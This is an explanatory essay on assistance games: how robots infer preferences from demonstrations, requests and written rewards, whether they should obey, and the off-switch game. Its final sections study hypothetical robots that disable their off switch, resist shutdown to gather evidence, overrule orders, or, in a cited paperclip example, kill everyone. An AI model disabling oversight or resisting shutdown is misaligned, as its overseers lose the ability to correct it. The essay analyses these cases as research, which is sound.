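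*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. In the paper's example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether Ruth allows it on the grass. If she does and is just going somewhere, she is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement. If she does and is teaching the robot, she always walks on the grass. If she doesn't allow it on the grass, she always takes the pavement.

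Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and then sees her on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is just acting, lowers that probability to one third. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero because it assumes she would have used the grass if it were allowed. The literal robot's conclusion is too weak if she is teaching, but if she just happened to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot has ruled out something that may well be true.

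Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for games in which both players receive the same reward. In order from best to worst, the pairs are:

1. a teaching human with a pragmatic robot;
2. a teaching human with a literal robot;
3. a merely acting human with a literal robot;
4. a merely acting human with a pragmatic robot.

Ties are possible, and each comparison follows from the definitions. The first pair does at least as well as the second because the pragmatic robot's strategy is the best response to a teacher. The second does at least as well as the third because a teacher does no worse with a literal robot than someone who is merely acting. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal robot's strategy is the best response to someone who is merely acting. The worst mismatch is therefore a robot that assumes a person is teaching when they are merely acting.

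This ranking means the literal robot is safer in the worst case, but not necessarily better on average. Suppose a short cut across the grass is worth 3 if Ruth allows it and −1 if she doesn't, while the pavement is worth 0. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal robot crosses the grass, since a one-third chance of 3 outweighs a two-thirds chance of −1. The pragmatic robot stays off the grass. The average rewards are as follows.

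| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is merely acting | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Ruth is teaching | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The pragmatic robot has the lowest score in the table, as the theorem implies it may. But it does better on average when the chance that Ruth is teaching is above one third. To choose between the two robots, a designer needs to know how often people teach and how closely their teaching resembles the model.

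Milli and Dragan tested this on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected with the coloured tiles. As the theory predicted, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were merely acting than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The pragmatic robot had done better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, but it did slightly worse with the human teachers, though that difference was not statistically significant.

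One reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot should still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too. A robot that assumed a blend of teaching and acting predicted people's movements much better but was no better at inferring the rewards.

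That last result seems odd, but Milli and Dragan construct an example in which a model is better at prediction and worse at inference. Recast in terms of drinks, the example has three visitors who want coffee and six who want tea, but the robot starts with even odds. One coffee drinker and two tea drinkers begin by filling the kettle, and the rest go straight to the coffee or the tea. With an accurate model, the robot expects a third of each group to fill the kettle first, so seeing someone do so leaves the odds even. If a less accurate model instead puts the tea drinkers' share at two thirds, the robot favours tea by two to one, which is the true ratio among the visitors who filled the kettle. The worse model gives the better answer because its error offsets the robot's mistaken prior. The example proves that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference, but it doesn't explain why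 the blend failed to help with the tiles.

### A reply from 2026

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a paper from July 2026, defends the pragmatic robot by arguing that a literal one can leave a person with no way of getting what she wants. Suppose Ruth and the robot are building with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, Ruth will add one, and the robot will add the last. She wants either a "square", which needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, or a "tower", which needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. The robot initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she wants the square.

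If she wants the square, she puts her block beside the stack. Someone who wanted the tower would do the same half the time, so the literal robot only raises the probability of a square to one third. The robot then puts the last block on top and completes a tower. Her only other move was to put her own block on top, which would have ruled out a square. Whichever move she chooses, the literal robot will build the wrong shape if it starts with a probability below one third for the square. The paper calls this limit on the robot's belief an inference ceiling, and it calls a robot that she can't redirect *incorrigible*.

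A pragmatic robot considers how a person would act if she expected a literal robot. If she wanted a tower, she would put her first block on top of the stack, because that leaves no doubt about her goal. So if she puts it beside the stack, the robot concludes that she wants a square. Starting with the top block takes a tower builder no extra effort, since she can place her two blocks in either order.

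The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies in games it calls action-separable. In these games, each goal has best signals that no other goal shares, and the human can send them without losing any reward. The blocks example qualifies, but the paperclips and staples example doesn't, because θ can take infinitely many values and the human has only three possible moves. In games that qualify, the robot can compute its strategy about as quickly as if it already knew the human's goal.

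The proof assumes that she reasons perfectly. If the literal robot she imagines has a β of 1, the paper's formulas imply that a block beside the stack raises the probability of a square from 20 per cent to 31 per cent when her own β is 1, to 53 per cent when it is 3 and to 95 per cent when it is 10. The pragmatic robot therefore builds the square only if she is fairly reliable.

The paper also answers Milli and Dragan, arguing that however accurate its model of the person is, a pragmatic robot responds more to what she does and so gives her more control. That holds for someone who knows how the robot will interpret her. But if a person is merely building, and starts a tower with the side block half the time, the pragmatic robot will turn those towers into squares. With a 20 per cent chance of a square, it gets 40 per cent of her shapes wrong, against 20 per cent for the literal robot. With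 a perfect teacher, the pragmatic robot gets none wrong and the literal robot still gets 20 per cent wrong. In this example, the pragmatic robot is therefore the better choice only if people teach more than half the time. The paper tested its method on simulated blocks, so how often people would teach remains unknown.

### Learning how a particular person communicates

A robot could learn from experience what a person's actions mean, without assuming she is either kind of person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, also from July 2026, studies a human and an assistant who repeatedly play a short game. In each round, the human knows what she currently wants and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and then both see the reward. Over time they can develop a shared convention, such as "when she holds up the blue mug, make tea".

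Finding the best convention is hard because there are so many. With ten possible wants, five human actions and five responses, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies. The paper simplifies the search by treating the assistant's strategy as a menu that pairs each human action with a response. In each round, the human picks the pair that best serves what she wants. An additional pair helps less when the menu already contains more useful pairs, a property called *submodularity*, and efficient algorithms exist for finding good menus with this property.

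The resulting algorithms guarantee an average reward that approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed convention would have earned. The paper shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The human's algorithm rarely changes its convention, and the assistant's adapts quickly when it does. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound on the average shortfall below that 63 per cent takes about sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two agree beforehand on a code for announcing new conventions.

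These guarantees require strong assumptions. The assistant learns the exact reward after every round, whereas Ruth's robot couldn't learn that much from her face. Ruth must follow a learning algorithm herself, and her preferences can't change in response to what the assistant does. The paper reports no experiments and leaves longer tasks with a single lasting goal for future work.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied a Minecraft task in which the player's plan for a house stays the same throughout. They recorded five people building houses, sometimes alone and sometimes with a human helper, and used the recordings to model how people play. They compared these models with ones that choose actions to maximize reward, with some randomness.

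| Model of the player | Error in predicting people's actions when alone | House finished after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, with some randomness | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitates and plans ahead | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | | 25% | 95% |

The reward-seeking model predicted poorly and built much too fast. This counts against using noisy rationality on its own for long tasks, where people hesitate, wander and follow habits. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. The model that combined imitation with planning came closest to people's pace, and the assistants trained with it also generally worked best with other models of players.

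The training method mattered as well. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm produced an assistant that built almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think it learned that building lost points because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the house and the player's next actions separately from deciding what to do. It then simulates sequences of moves and picks the most promising. In tests with the best player model, the resulting assistant built 26 per cent of the house, against 3 per cent for one trained to imitate the human helper.

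In a test with real people, Laidlaw and colleagues had each participant build the same house five times. After a practice round, participants built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the human 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitation-trained assistant 1.7. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from their corrections.

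The assistant did this without any language, but it had already trained on many similar houses, so it had a good idea of what people build before the player placed a block. A robot new to Ruth's kitchen has no comparable record of what she wants, and she may not have the patience to show it everything.

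## How should a machine interpret a request?

Ruth can avoid most of the demonstrating by asking for what she wants. Saying "Could you get me a coffee?" takes two seconds and identifies one errand out of thousands of possible ones. But the request doesn't specify how much she would pay or how long she would wait, so the robot has to decide how much to infer from her words.

The robot could carry out the words literally, in which case any plan that ends with Ruth holding a coffee will do. It could obey the request as she probably meant it. "Do What I Mean" software, which dates from 1970, took this approach with programmers. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) explains that the software corrected their errors by interpreting the intent behind what they wrote. Or the robot could treat the request as evidence about her preferences, as it would if she had made the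 coffee herself, and choose the action that looks best given everything it knows about her.

These approaches lead to the same action on most errands. If the café on the corner sells coffee for 4 dollars, as Ruth expects, the robot buys one. But suppose the café is shut and the only coffee for sale costs 15 dollars in a hotel lobby. A robot that follows the request literally buys it. A robot that guesses her intent has little evidence to use, because Ruth wasn't thinking about hotel coffee when she asked. A robot that treats the request as evidence of her preferences can estimate whether she would pay 15 dollars, given that she asked for coffee when she expected it to cost 4.

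### What a request reveals

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) argues for treating requests as evidence of a person's preferences. In one of its examples, a person named Harriet gives an order to fetch coffee, which Russell describes as "a way of conveying some information about Harriet's preferences". In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Conn (2016) asked him how this approach deals with people who state their wishes incorrectly. Russell replied that what we ask for is evidence of what we really want, but "it's not ground truth".

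At a minimum, Ruth's request shows that she prefers coffee to no coffee, all other things being equal. A robot could act on this without knowing anything else about her, but other things are rarely equal. Coffee costs money, and the robot can't tell from this minimal reading how she weighs the coffee against the money.

Russell infers more from Ruth's request for coffee by considering why she made it. She probably wouldn't send the robot out if she thought there was no coffee nearby or that it was very expensive. So the robot can infer that she believes she can get coffee nearby at a price she is willing to pay. If it finds coffee at such a price, it can buy it. If the only coffee is miles away or very expensive, it may do better to report back.

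Suppose a coffee is worth between 0 and 20 dollars to Ruth, with all values equally likely, and she asks for one, expecting to pay 4 dollars. She wouldn't ask if it were worth less than 4 dollars to her, so the request shows that it is worth between 4 and 20 dollars, or 12 on average.

If the robot buys the 15-dollar coffee, she therefore loses 3 dollars on average. If it comes home with nothing, she neither gains nor loses. If it asks first, she will say yes only if the coffee is worth more than 15 dollars to her. The chance of that is 5 in 16, and she then gains 2.50 dollars on average. Asking is therefore worth about 78 cents to her, minus whatever she would pay to avoid the interruption.

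The same calculation works for other prices. Say an interruption costs Ruth 50 cents' worth of patience.

| Price of the coffee | Average gain if the robot buys | Average gain if it asks first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.00 | 7.50 | Buy |
| 6 | 6.00 | 5.63 | Buy |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.63 | Ask |
| 15 | −3.00 | 0.28 | Ask |
| 18 | −6.00 | −0.38 | Come home |

The robot should buy the coffee without asking if it costs up to 8 dollars, ask if it costs between 8 and 16, and give up above 16. These limits follow from what the robot can infer from the request and the cost of asking a question, so nobody had to program them as rules about coffee. Russell makes a similar calculation for a robot that might book Harriet an expensive hotel, which could be worth between −40 and +60 to her. Booking it straight away is worth 10 on average, while explaining the plan and letting her veto it is worth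 18.

What a request reveals also depends on what the person believes. If Ruth knew that the café was shut and the hotel charged 15 dollars, the same words would show that the coffee was worth at least 15 dollars to her. The average of the possible values would then be 17.50, and the robot should buy the coffee without asking her first. So the robot needs some idea of what she knows as well as what she wants.

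The example assumes that Ruth always thinks about the price before she asks. If she often asks without thinking, her request does less to rule out that she values the coffee only a little, and the robot should check with her sooner. She also may not want coffee in particular. Russell points out that Harriet may just need perking up, so tea or a cola might please her just as much. A robot in the hotel lobby could usefully mention that the shop next door sells tea.

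### The Rational Speech Acts model

Russell's analysis follows the philosopher H. Paul Grice, who proposed maxims for inferring what people mean beyond the literal meaning of their words. *Pragmatics*, a branch of linguistics, studies such inferences, and the Rational Speech Acts model expresses them as calculations. *Modeling pragmatic inference*, an online textbook chapter, works through an example in which someone says that some of the apples are red. The numbers are the same for a request about cookies.

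Suppose there are three cookies in the tin, and Ruth asks the robot to pack some of them for her son. The robot initially considers it equally likely that she wants it to pack none, one, two or three. It assumes she could have said "none", "some" or "all".

1. The *literal listener* excludes only what the words exclude. "Some" is true of one, two or three cookies, so each gets a probability of one third. "All" is true only of three.
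2. The *speaker* chooses her words according to how well they would inform the literal listener. If she wants all three packed, "all" would make the listener certain of that, while "some" would give it a probability of only one third. In the simplest version she chooses in proportion to these numbers, so she says "all" three times in four and "some" once in four. If she wants one or two packed, "some" is the only phrase that fits, so she always says it.
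3. The *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule, using that speaker as its model of the person.

| Ruth wants packed | Literal listener's belief after "some" | How often she would say "some" | Pragmatic listener's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cookie | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Two cookies | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| All three | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

A robot that followed her words literally could empty the tin and still do what she asked. The pragmatic robot gives only an 11 per cent chance that she wants it emptied, because if she did, she would probably have said "all".

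In symbols, and leaving aside the effort of saying each phrase, the speaker's rule is

P(words | meaning) ∝ P_literal(meaning | words)^α

This is the noisy-rationality formula with α in place of β. The reward for a phrase is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener assigns to the right meaning. Ho and colleagues used a formula of the same form for people who teach by demonstration, so a single model covers a teacher choosing a route and a speaker choosing a word. With α at 4 instead of 1, Ruth chooses her words more carefully, and the chance that she wants all three cookies packed falls to 0.6 per cent.

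The inference depends on what else the speaker could have said. If the robot thought that she could not have said "all", the probability of three cookies would go back up to one third. The inference also depends on what the speaker knows. Goodman and Stuhlmuller (2013) show that knowing what a speaker has been able to see can cancel the "not all" inference. Someone who has checked only two of three apples can't say that all of them are red, so her saying "some" tells us little about the third.

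The speaker can also cancel the inference herself. In an example from Huang and Snedeker (2009), Cookie Monster admits to eating some of the cookies, then adds that he ate all of them. He hasn't contradicted himself, because "some" doesn't literally mean "not all". A robot should therefore treat its pragmatic inferences as probabilities that it can revise. If Ruth calls out "actually, pack the lot", she is giving the robot more evidence about the same wish, not a second order that conflicts with the first.

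### Learning lasting preferences from requests

A robot that runs errands for years should learn something from each request that it can use in later ones. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who asks a booking system for "the JetBlue flight", which is also expensive. From the flight alone, the system might conclude that she likes both JetBlue and high prices, but her describing it by airline rather than price suggests that she cares about the airline. She may still prefer cheap flights when the airline is the same.

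Lin and colleagues assume that people choose their words for two purposes, to get the right action now and to describe what they like in general. Their model of the speaker mixes the two:

P(words | preferences) = w · P_action + (1 − w) · P_reward

P_action is the probability that she would use these words to get a listener to pick the best available flight. P_reward is the probability that she would use them to describe her preferences, whatever flights were available. The weight w measures how near-sighted she is, and was one half in the experiments. The system uses Bayes' rule to infer her preferences from her words.

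To test the model, Lin and colleagues paired online workers to play a flight-booking game. One player, the user, received a hidden set of preferences over eight flight features, such as airline and price. In the first round, the user saw three flights and described the best one to the other player, the assistant. Each later round had three new flights, and the assistant could either guess the best one or ask for another description. Both players lost points for wrong guesses, and right guesses earned more if the assistant hadn't asked for help. The user therefore had a reason to say things that would also help in later rounds. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages, from "i like the flight that is $64" to long lists of likes and dislikes.

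The researchers then gave the messages to their model and tested whether the preferences it inferred picked out the right flight in 1,000 new sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

| What the model learned from | Right flight in new sets |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words referred to | 52.8% |
| Only the words, as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

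Using both was significantly better than using either alone, but only 1.3 percentage points better than using the words alone. For comparison, a model with perfect information about three of the eight preferences and none about the rest would score about 60 per cent.

Words helped most at the start, because people tend to mention what they care about most. Later messages added less because people also tend to repeat themselves, while each newly chosen flight gave some evidence about all eight features. A request also contains a kind of demonstration, because when Ruth asks for a particular flight, the robot sees which one she would have picked and can learn from the choice as if she had made it herself.

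A machine cannot easily tell how far ahead a speaker is thinking. If she says "I like the cheap JetBlue flight", she may like JetBlue in general, or she may have mentioned it only because two cheap flights were on offer. Lin and colleagues found that a system that was told in each round whether to rely on the words or on the flight would score 62.9 per cent, so working this out would raise the score more than mixing the two in fixed proportions does.

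These figures probably make the method look better than it is. The test used the 91 games in which the players scored highest, and the researchers had assigned players their preferences and rewarded them with points for communicating those preferences. Ruth gets no such reward, and she may not know how much she would pay to avoid a stopover until someone offers her one.

### Written objectives

Engineers usually give a machine its objective by writing a reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that the machine should treat this function as evidence of what the designer wants, even though it looks more definitive than a casual remark. The designer writes it with certain situations in mind, so if she leaves something out, she may not have expected it to come up.

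Suppose that while her son is staying with his grandmother, Ruth writes the robot a list of points for its morning routine: ten for hot coffee by seven, and minus one for every spill. She tries the list for a week and it works well. Then her son comes home. A robot that took the list literally would grind beans at six even if the noise would wake her son, because the list has no penalty for waking anyone. But a forty-point penalty for waking a child wouldn't have changed the robot's behavior during the trial week, since there was no child to wake. Leaving out the penalty is therefore no evidence that Ruth doesn't mind her son being woken.

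*Inverse reward design* makes this inference with the noisy-rationality rule. The options are the reward functions that she could have written, and each one stands for the behaviour it would produce in the situations she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations)

The 2017 paper compares this to pragmatic language interpretation, with the designer as the speaker. One of its approximations treats a request much like a set of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would have behaved in the original situations if it had followed the written function, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if an expert had demonstrated that behaviour β times. This number is larger when the robot assumes the designer is better at writing objectives.

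Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot crossing a grid to reach a target. The designer's map had only dirt and grass on the way, so her reward function favoured dirt over grass and ignored lava. On the test map, 5 per cent of the squares were lava. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's map, so the robot remained uncertain about how bad lava was.

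Knowing this isn't enough to keep the robot safe. If lava is as likely to be worth +10 as −10, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximises average reward will take a short cut through it. The researchers therefore had the robot consider a sample of the reward functions she might have meant and choose the route that did best under the worst of them. This robot went into the lava less often than one that took the written function literally. It also did better when lava looked like the target to one of its two sensors, because it had no reason to trust that sensor over the other and headed for a place where both agreed.

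In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still avoided lava if the designer had based her reward function directly on those measurements. It did worse if she had first trained a classifier to sort every square into dirt, grass or target, and had based her rewards on its output. This made the inference harder, because the robot had to find rewards for the raw measurements that would match the behaviour her function produced, and also estimate its uncertainty about them.

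This caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would love, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers expect that the main way to solve this will be to ask her follow-up questions. They also used a simple model of her mistakes and didn't test it on people. A designer who makes the same mistake every time she writes an objective would mislead the robot.

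A follow-up paper, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), makes the designer's job easier by letting her write a separate reward function for each environment. The robot combines these as evidence about one set of preferences. Ruth could then write one list for school days and another for holidays, instead of a single list that works for both.

### Should the robot obey?

A robot that treats requests as evidence will sometimes decide not to do what Ruth asks, and in some cases this is clearly right. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. The right choice is less clear when a competent adult gives an order that looks like a mistake.

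Milli and colleagues study this with a repeated assistance game in which the person is noisily rational. In each round, she gives the robot an order, and it either obeys or does something else. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward the robot earns, on average, than it would by following her orders.

If a robot has a correct model of the person giving it orders, its best policy is provably to infer her preferences from all her orders so far and act on the average of its beliefs about them. On average, this robot never does worse than one that obeys blindly, and blind obedience is the best policy only if she never makes a mistake. Inference helps because any single order may be a mistake, but many orders together show what she usually wants.

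Suppose Ruth now orders one of the same three drinks instead of making it herself. Instant coffee is worth 2 to her, the others are worth 0, and β is 1, so she orders instant coffee on 79 per cent of mornings. An obedient robot earns an average of 1.57 per morning. A robot that infers her preferences will eventually be sure of her favourite and earn 2 by making it every day, but to do this it must ignore her order on the 21 per cent of mornings when she asks for something else.

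In simulations with ten possible actions and random preferences, Milli and colleagues found the same trade-off. As the robot learned, its advantage grew and its obedience fell, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person giving them. The more mistakes the person made, the more the robot could eventually gain by overruling her, but the longer it took to learn what she wanted.

### When the robot's model leaves something out

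Now suppose that Ruth wants tea when she has a sore throat, but the model used by the robot that corrects her slips doesn't include sore throats. It treats an order for tea as another slip and brings her instant coffee. If tea is worth 2 to her on those mornings and coffee is worth nothing, the obedient robot still earns 1.57 on average, because she orders the right drink 79 per cent of the time with or without a sore throat. The robot that corrects her slips now earns 2 only on the mornings when her throat is fine. If she has a sore throat on more than 21 per cent of mornings, she is better off with the obedient robot.

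In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that when the robot's model omitted features the person cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model included extra features that didn't matter to her, the robot was more obedient than necessary early on but eventually gained the full advantage over blind obedience. They conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

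An overly simple model of a person's preferences can prevent a robot from obeying some orders. Suppose the robot assumes Ruth wants either as much coffee as possible, which makes a large cup best, or as little as possible, which makes a small cup best. A medium cup is never the best choice under this model, so the robot will bring something else however often she orders one.

More experience may not fix this. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), shows that a robot with an incomplete model of the person's preferences can keep choosing worse actions indefinitely. In Russell's example, Harriet values paperclips at 12 cents, but her robot considers only values between 25 and 75 cents possible. As evidence accumulates, the robot becomes certain that the value is 25 cents, and it then sees no reason to ask her or let her switch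 it off.

Milli and colleagues suggest two safeguards. The first is for the robot to ignore its prior beliefs and assume whatever preferences would make the person's orders most probable. Such a robot follows her first order if any preferences in its model could justify it. If her mistakes follow the noisy-rationality formula, misjudging her reliability also doesn't change the robot's decisions, though it can change those of the theoretically best robot.

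The second safeguard uses this property to detect missing features. The robot always obeys the first ten orders, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. The answer should nearly always be yes. If it isn't, the robot's model probably leaves out something she cares about, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

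### The case for obedience

A robot's model of a real person will almost certainly leave something out, so Milli and colleagues want robots to err on the side of obedience for now. Their long-term aim, though, is a robot that decides intelligently when to follow orders.

Obedience also makes a robot predictable. If Ruth asks an obedient robot for tea, she gets tea every time, so she can plan around it and see at once when she ordered the wrong thing. A robot that infers her preferences may respond differently to the same request, depending on everything she has asked for before. If it brings coffee, she can't easily tell whether it misheard her, overruled her or ran out of tea.

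The calculation that favoured the inferring robot counted only the drinks, but Ruth may also mind being overruled by a machine, even when it is right. In the drinks example, overruling her gains at most 2 points each time. If she minds it by more than that, the obedient robot serves her better, even if every order the inferring robot ignores was a slip. A designer could include this in the robot's model of her preferences, but could easily leave it out.

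Even an obedient robot must interpret its orders, for example to decide whether "some of the cookies" lets it empty the tin. Developers of language models have adopted rules that combine obedience with attention to intent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says its models should consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) says Claude should avoid reading instructions too literally or too liberally, and should respect people's right to make their own decisions. A robot that followed rules like these would presumably make Ruth the tea, though it might mention that she usually has coffee.

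## How can a request become an overriding goal?

So far Ruth's robot has either obeyed her requests or used them as evidence of what she wants. It could also adopt a request as its entire objective. It would then sacrifice anything else she cares about to get her coffee, and a capable enough robot would have a reason to stop her from cancelling the errand.

### From a request to an objective

The argument has three steps.

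1. A request names one outcome. When Ruth asks for a coffee, she says nothing about her savings, her sleeping son or the neighbour's milk.
2. A robot that makes this outcome its whole objective gives everything else a weight of zero. Any cost is then acceptable for any increase in the chance of coffee, however small. King Midas had this trouble when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food and his daughter.
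3. Almost any objective gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid interruption, because both make success more likely.

Suppose the robot's plan has a 98 per cent chance of working, and there is a 1 per cent chance that Ruth will change her mind and switch the robot off. Disabling the switch raises the chance of success to 99 per cent. If getting the coffee is the robot's only goal, it should disable the switch. It should also spend her savings on a second coffee machine if that adds another tenth of a percentage point.

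Russell's version of the third step is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this line to argue against the view that a machine will resist being switched off only if someone programs it to preserve itself. The robot has to keep running to fetch the coffee, just as it has to keep its battery charged, even if it has no fear of death. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but this robot would have a reason to prevent that.

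The argument is about what a competent machine would have reason to do. The robot must also know that Ruth can switch it off and have some way of stopping her. The second step is the easiest to challenge, since designers can choose a different objective. But under the standard model they would have to specify everything else that matters, and Russell expects this to become less workable as AI moves into real-world applications.

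Demonstrations raise the problem less directly, because people have to balance their wants against one another when they act. When Ruth makes coffee, she also leaves the grinder alone, uses her own milk and stops if her son calls out. A robot that watches her gets some evidence about all these preferences, whereas her request mentions only the coffee.

But the robot can't use that evidence if it considers too few hypotheses. If it only tries to work out which drink Ruth wants, as in the three-drinks example, after enough mornings it will be nearly certain that she wants instant coffee. If it then adopts "Ruth has instant coffee" as its objective, it will behave just like the robot that adopted her request. It also can't learn much about off switches from how she makes coffee, because Ruth doesn't have one.

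### The off-switch game

Russell's proposed remedy is to keep the robot uncertain about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a small assistance game. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

- it can act at once, which yields U;
- it can defer, by announcing the action and letting her press the off switch, which yields U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she doesn't;
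- it can switch itself off, which yields 0.

If she never makes a mistake, she lets the robot go ahead only when U isn't negative. Deferring is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. This can't be less than the ordinary average of U or less than zero, so the robot never does worse by deferring. It does strictly better if it thinks U could be positive or negative.

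Suppose Ruth has asked for coffee at six and the robot is about to grind some beans. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that she would welcome this, in which case grinding is worth 10 to her, and a 20 per cent chance that the noise would ruin her morning, in which case it is worth −20.

Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If Ruth never errs, deferring to her is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she prevents the harm and keeps the benefit. If she makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time, she blocks a few good actions and permits a few bad ones, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 20 = 7.4.

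Now suppose the robot has made her request its objective and is certain that grinding the beans is worth 10.

| | Acts at once | Defers to a perfect judge | Defers to one who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain robot | 4 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Certain robot | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

The certain robot prefers to act because it calculates that Ruth could only reach for the switch by mistake, so letting her reach it would lose half a point on average. If the uncertain robot's odds are right, Ruth loses 3.4 points because of this confidence.

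This doesn't require complete certainty. If Ruth errs 5 per cent of the time, the robot should defer only if it sees at least a 2.6 per cent chance of harm. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, it should defer unless she errs more than a third of the time. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) also find that a robot has less reason to allow a switch-off if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot must be uncertain to defer to an imperfectly rational person.

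The person's decision must also depend on how good the action is. If Ruth's toddler nephew presses the switch half the time at random, deferring to him is worth half of 4, or 2, and the robot should ignore him.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

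Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions carry information, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

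Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

A robot that is uncertain about what people want may not stay uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument. Suppose a robot is cooking one of three breakfasts for Ruth. She reaches for the off switch, so the robot concludes that it picked the wrong breakfast and that the other two are equally likely to be right. The right breakfast is worth 100 to her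 and a wrong one is worth nothing, so guessing between the other two has an expected value of 50. If Ruth would make herself a version of the right breakfast worth 60, the robot does better to let her switch it off.

That is how uncertainty is supposed to help, but the robot could also prevent the switch-off, find out which breakfast she wants and then cook it, for a full 100. Arbital argues that a robot that foresees this has a reason to protect itself while it is still uncertain.

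Ruth gets an excellent breakfast if what she wants is on the robot's list, but she may not if it isn't. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks them the colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Being uncertain and asking didn't help because the machine doubted only the colour, not whether people wanted the paperclips.

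Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related limitation. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources may disable the switch, consult them and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats having no other source as a third condition for deference, in addition to well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions make sense.

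Astral Codex Ten also published an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell replied that the paperclip machine could exist only if its designers had given every other human preference a probability of zero. He added that staying on to observe is itself an action, and the robot should ask permission for it unless it is sure that doing so is harmless, since it might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. If the robot ended up with a slightly wrong objective that still gave people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, he argued, they would probably do far better than they would unaided.

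Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks any learning rule that anyone can currently state would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a machine that people never needed to switch off, but it still wouldn't let them switch it off. It would resist just as much if they had made a mistake in the rule.

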